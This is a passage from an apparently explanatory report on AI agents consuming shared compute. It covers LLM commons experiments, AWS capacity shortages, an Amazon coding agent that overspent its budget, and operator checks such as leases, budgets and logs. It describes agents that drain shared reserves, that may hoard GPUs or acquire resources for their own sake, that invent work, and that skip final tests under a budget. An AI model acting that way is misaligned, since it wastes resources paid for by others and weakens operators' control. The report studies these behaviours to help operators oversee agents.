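Researchers have tested whether agents show restraint when they share a resource, though seldom with computing capacity. They usually start from GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its fishery version, agents play fishermen who decide each month how much to catch and then discuss it (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). A game lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the fish stock collapses. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the 2024 models kept the stock alive, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches.

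Newer models also overdraw when a resource is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model share an energy reserve that refills over time. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going and could not communicate with the others. All three groups preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest.

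Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that a purely selfish agent would have kept the reserve going if it gave future supply substantial weight. The models drained it, as a selfish agent would if it cared much less about later rounds.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could propose rules as code and vote on them. This helped them survive when fish were plentiful. When the fishery could not support all five, they proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

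These results are hard to apply to GPU hoarding. Overfishing leaves fewer fish to breed, but a GPU works just as well after someone has held it for a month. The agents also took resources to use them, not to keep them in reserve, and an agent that gives little weight to the future has less reason to keep a reserve. The experiments therefore suggest that agents might start too many jobs at once, but give little reason to expect them to reserve GPUs for later use.

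### Reports from inside Amazon

In August 2026, The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* reported that AWS leaders had told engineers in May to save capacity wherever they could, on ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips. One engineer said getting servers now took a few days instead of a few hours. Another source said that teams had deadlines later in the year for reducing their use, and that engineers were shutting down idle servers they had started for software development.

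Agents contribute to this shortage indirectly, by adding to demand. The idle servers in the article belonged to engineers. A consultant told The Information that companies need more processors because more employees build software with agents. Intel executives said that running AI models took one processor for every four GPUs in April and that the ratio was approaching one to one by July. Intel benefits from that claim because it sells processors. The article also attributes the shortage to a lack of memory chips and data-centre space.

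AWS disputes the story. It told The Information that it still met the "overwhelming majority" of internal and external needs and worked with its teams as it always had. According to *CPU算力有多缺？*, a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, a spokesperson called the claims about AWS's server business inaccurate. Other coverage, such as 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*, relies on The Information's article, so the claims about long waits and deadlines come from a few unnamed people. Those people describe longer waits and orders to cut use, but no fixed ration for each team.

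AWS also advises customers to move to a smaller server if they use less than 40% of their current server's processor and memory capacity over four weeks, a general rule that would be awkward for agents. ScaleOps' customer, whose workload briefly needed 42 processors, could average well below 40% and still run short on a smaller server. Renting the processors only for each burst would suit that workload better, if they were available within seconds.

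In a second Amazon story, *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*, Morales (2026) reports that the task went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000. Amazon spent the money on tokens, so the case isn't evidence that agents keep servers running. It suggests that nothing stopped the spending when it reached the budget.

ComputeWise can't fill that gap, because it stops timing when the agent answers or its last job ends. Developers' accounts of surprise cloud bills could show how servers get left running, but not how often, because people mostly write about the expensive cases.

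### Three explanations for the same idle GPU

Suppose an agent finishes an experiment and keeps eight GPUs for another 12 hours. It may have started them with a default setting that nobody told it to change. It may be keeping them because the queue is long and it has another experiment to run. Or it may tend to acquire and keep resources whether or not it needs them. All three would produce the same readings in a monitoring tool.

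An operator can tell them apart by changing the agent's situation and watching what it does:

| Explanation | The agent learns that the wait is one minute | The agent learns that there is no more work | The operator takes the GPUs back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default nobody cleaned up | Keeps them | Keeps them unless told to shut them down | Doesn't request them again |
| Response to the queue | Releases them | Releases them | Requests them again when it has a job |
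| Pursuit of resources for their own sake | Keeps them | Keeps them, perhaps with a new reason | Requests them again without a job |

The operator could run the same task 20 times with a stated wait of one minute and 20 times with a stated wait of two days. If the agent keeps its GPUs between experiments in three of the short-wait runs and 17 of the long-wait runs, it is holding them mostly because of the wait. If it keeps them in 17 runs of each kind, the operator should take the GPUs back after the task and see whether the agent asks for more.

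The agent's instructions need checking first. An agent told to keep every GPU busy may invent work to do so, and one told to protect its own supply, as in the energy experiment, may overdraw because of that instruction. Either could appear to want resources for their own sake.

Neglected defaults are the explanation that best fits the existing evidence. Adding one sentence stopped Sonnet from leaving GPUs idle on the list of short jobs, and Oracle's agents left most of their time unused, which would be odd if they sought compute for its own sake. But the Oracle study didn't test for that, and ComputeWise gives agents their GPUs for the whole task, so it can't show how they would respond to a queue.

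### Turning the remedies into checks

The simplest protection against abandoned servers is a short lease, which ends unless someone renews it. If an agent's session ends at 18:00 on Friday and nobody notices its eight GPUs until 09:00 on Monday, they cost $1,512 at $3 per GPU-hour. A two-hour lease limits that to $48. The lease has to run on the operator's system, because an agent that has crashed can't end it. It should renew automatically while a job is computing, so that an eight-hour evaluation isn't cut off. To renew a lease on idle GPUs, the agent should have to name its next job, since repeating a renewal command takes no effort.

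Every request should also name a person who pays for it, and that person's bill should include the GPUs the agent holds as well as its tokens. Counting all of a payer's agents together closes the loophole in the example of 14 users. The payer should get a message when a session ends with a server still running.

Budgets work better when they are set per task rather than per team. *Agent in a Bottle* is a useful example. It gives each run one GPU, ten hours and five million tokens, and the agent can check how much time and how many tokens remain. The budget has to state what it covers, or an agent may skip its final tests, as happened at Oracle. Sharing one budget across several tasks can also cause failures. In *R³-Bench*, models given one budget for six problems failed some that they could solve separately. When the budget was tight, this was usually because they had spent it on the other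 problems.

An agent that reaches its limit should have to stop or get the payer's approval to continue, which would have reduced the damage in Amazon's coding task. Unused time should return to the pool automatically. Telling the agent to use its whole budget would encourage the same pointless work that people run to protect their quotas.

Logs should record how much capacity each agent was allocated, how much it used, and how much its task required. In the optimizer task, the agent held four GPUs for 19 hours, or 76 GPU-hours. The GPUs were busy for about 71 of those GPU-hours, but only about 15 were needed to get the answer. A log of only allocated and active time would show 93% utilization, although about four-fifths of the GPU time the agent held went to idle GPUs or unneeded work.

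To count how much of an agent's work was needed, an operator has to compare the log with a plan. The operator could have the agent list its jobs before it starts, along with the results that would make each one unnecessary, and then check which jobs kept running after those results came in. For exploratory research, where nobody can write the list in advance, a person could review a random sample of finished runs instead.
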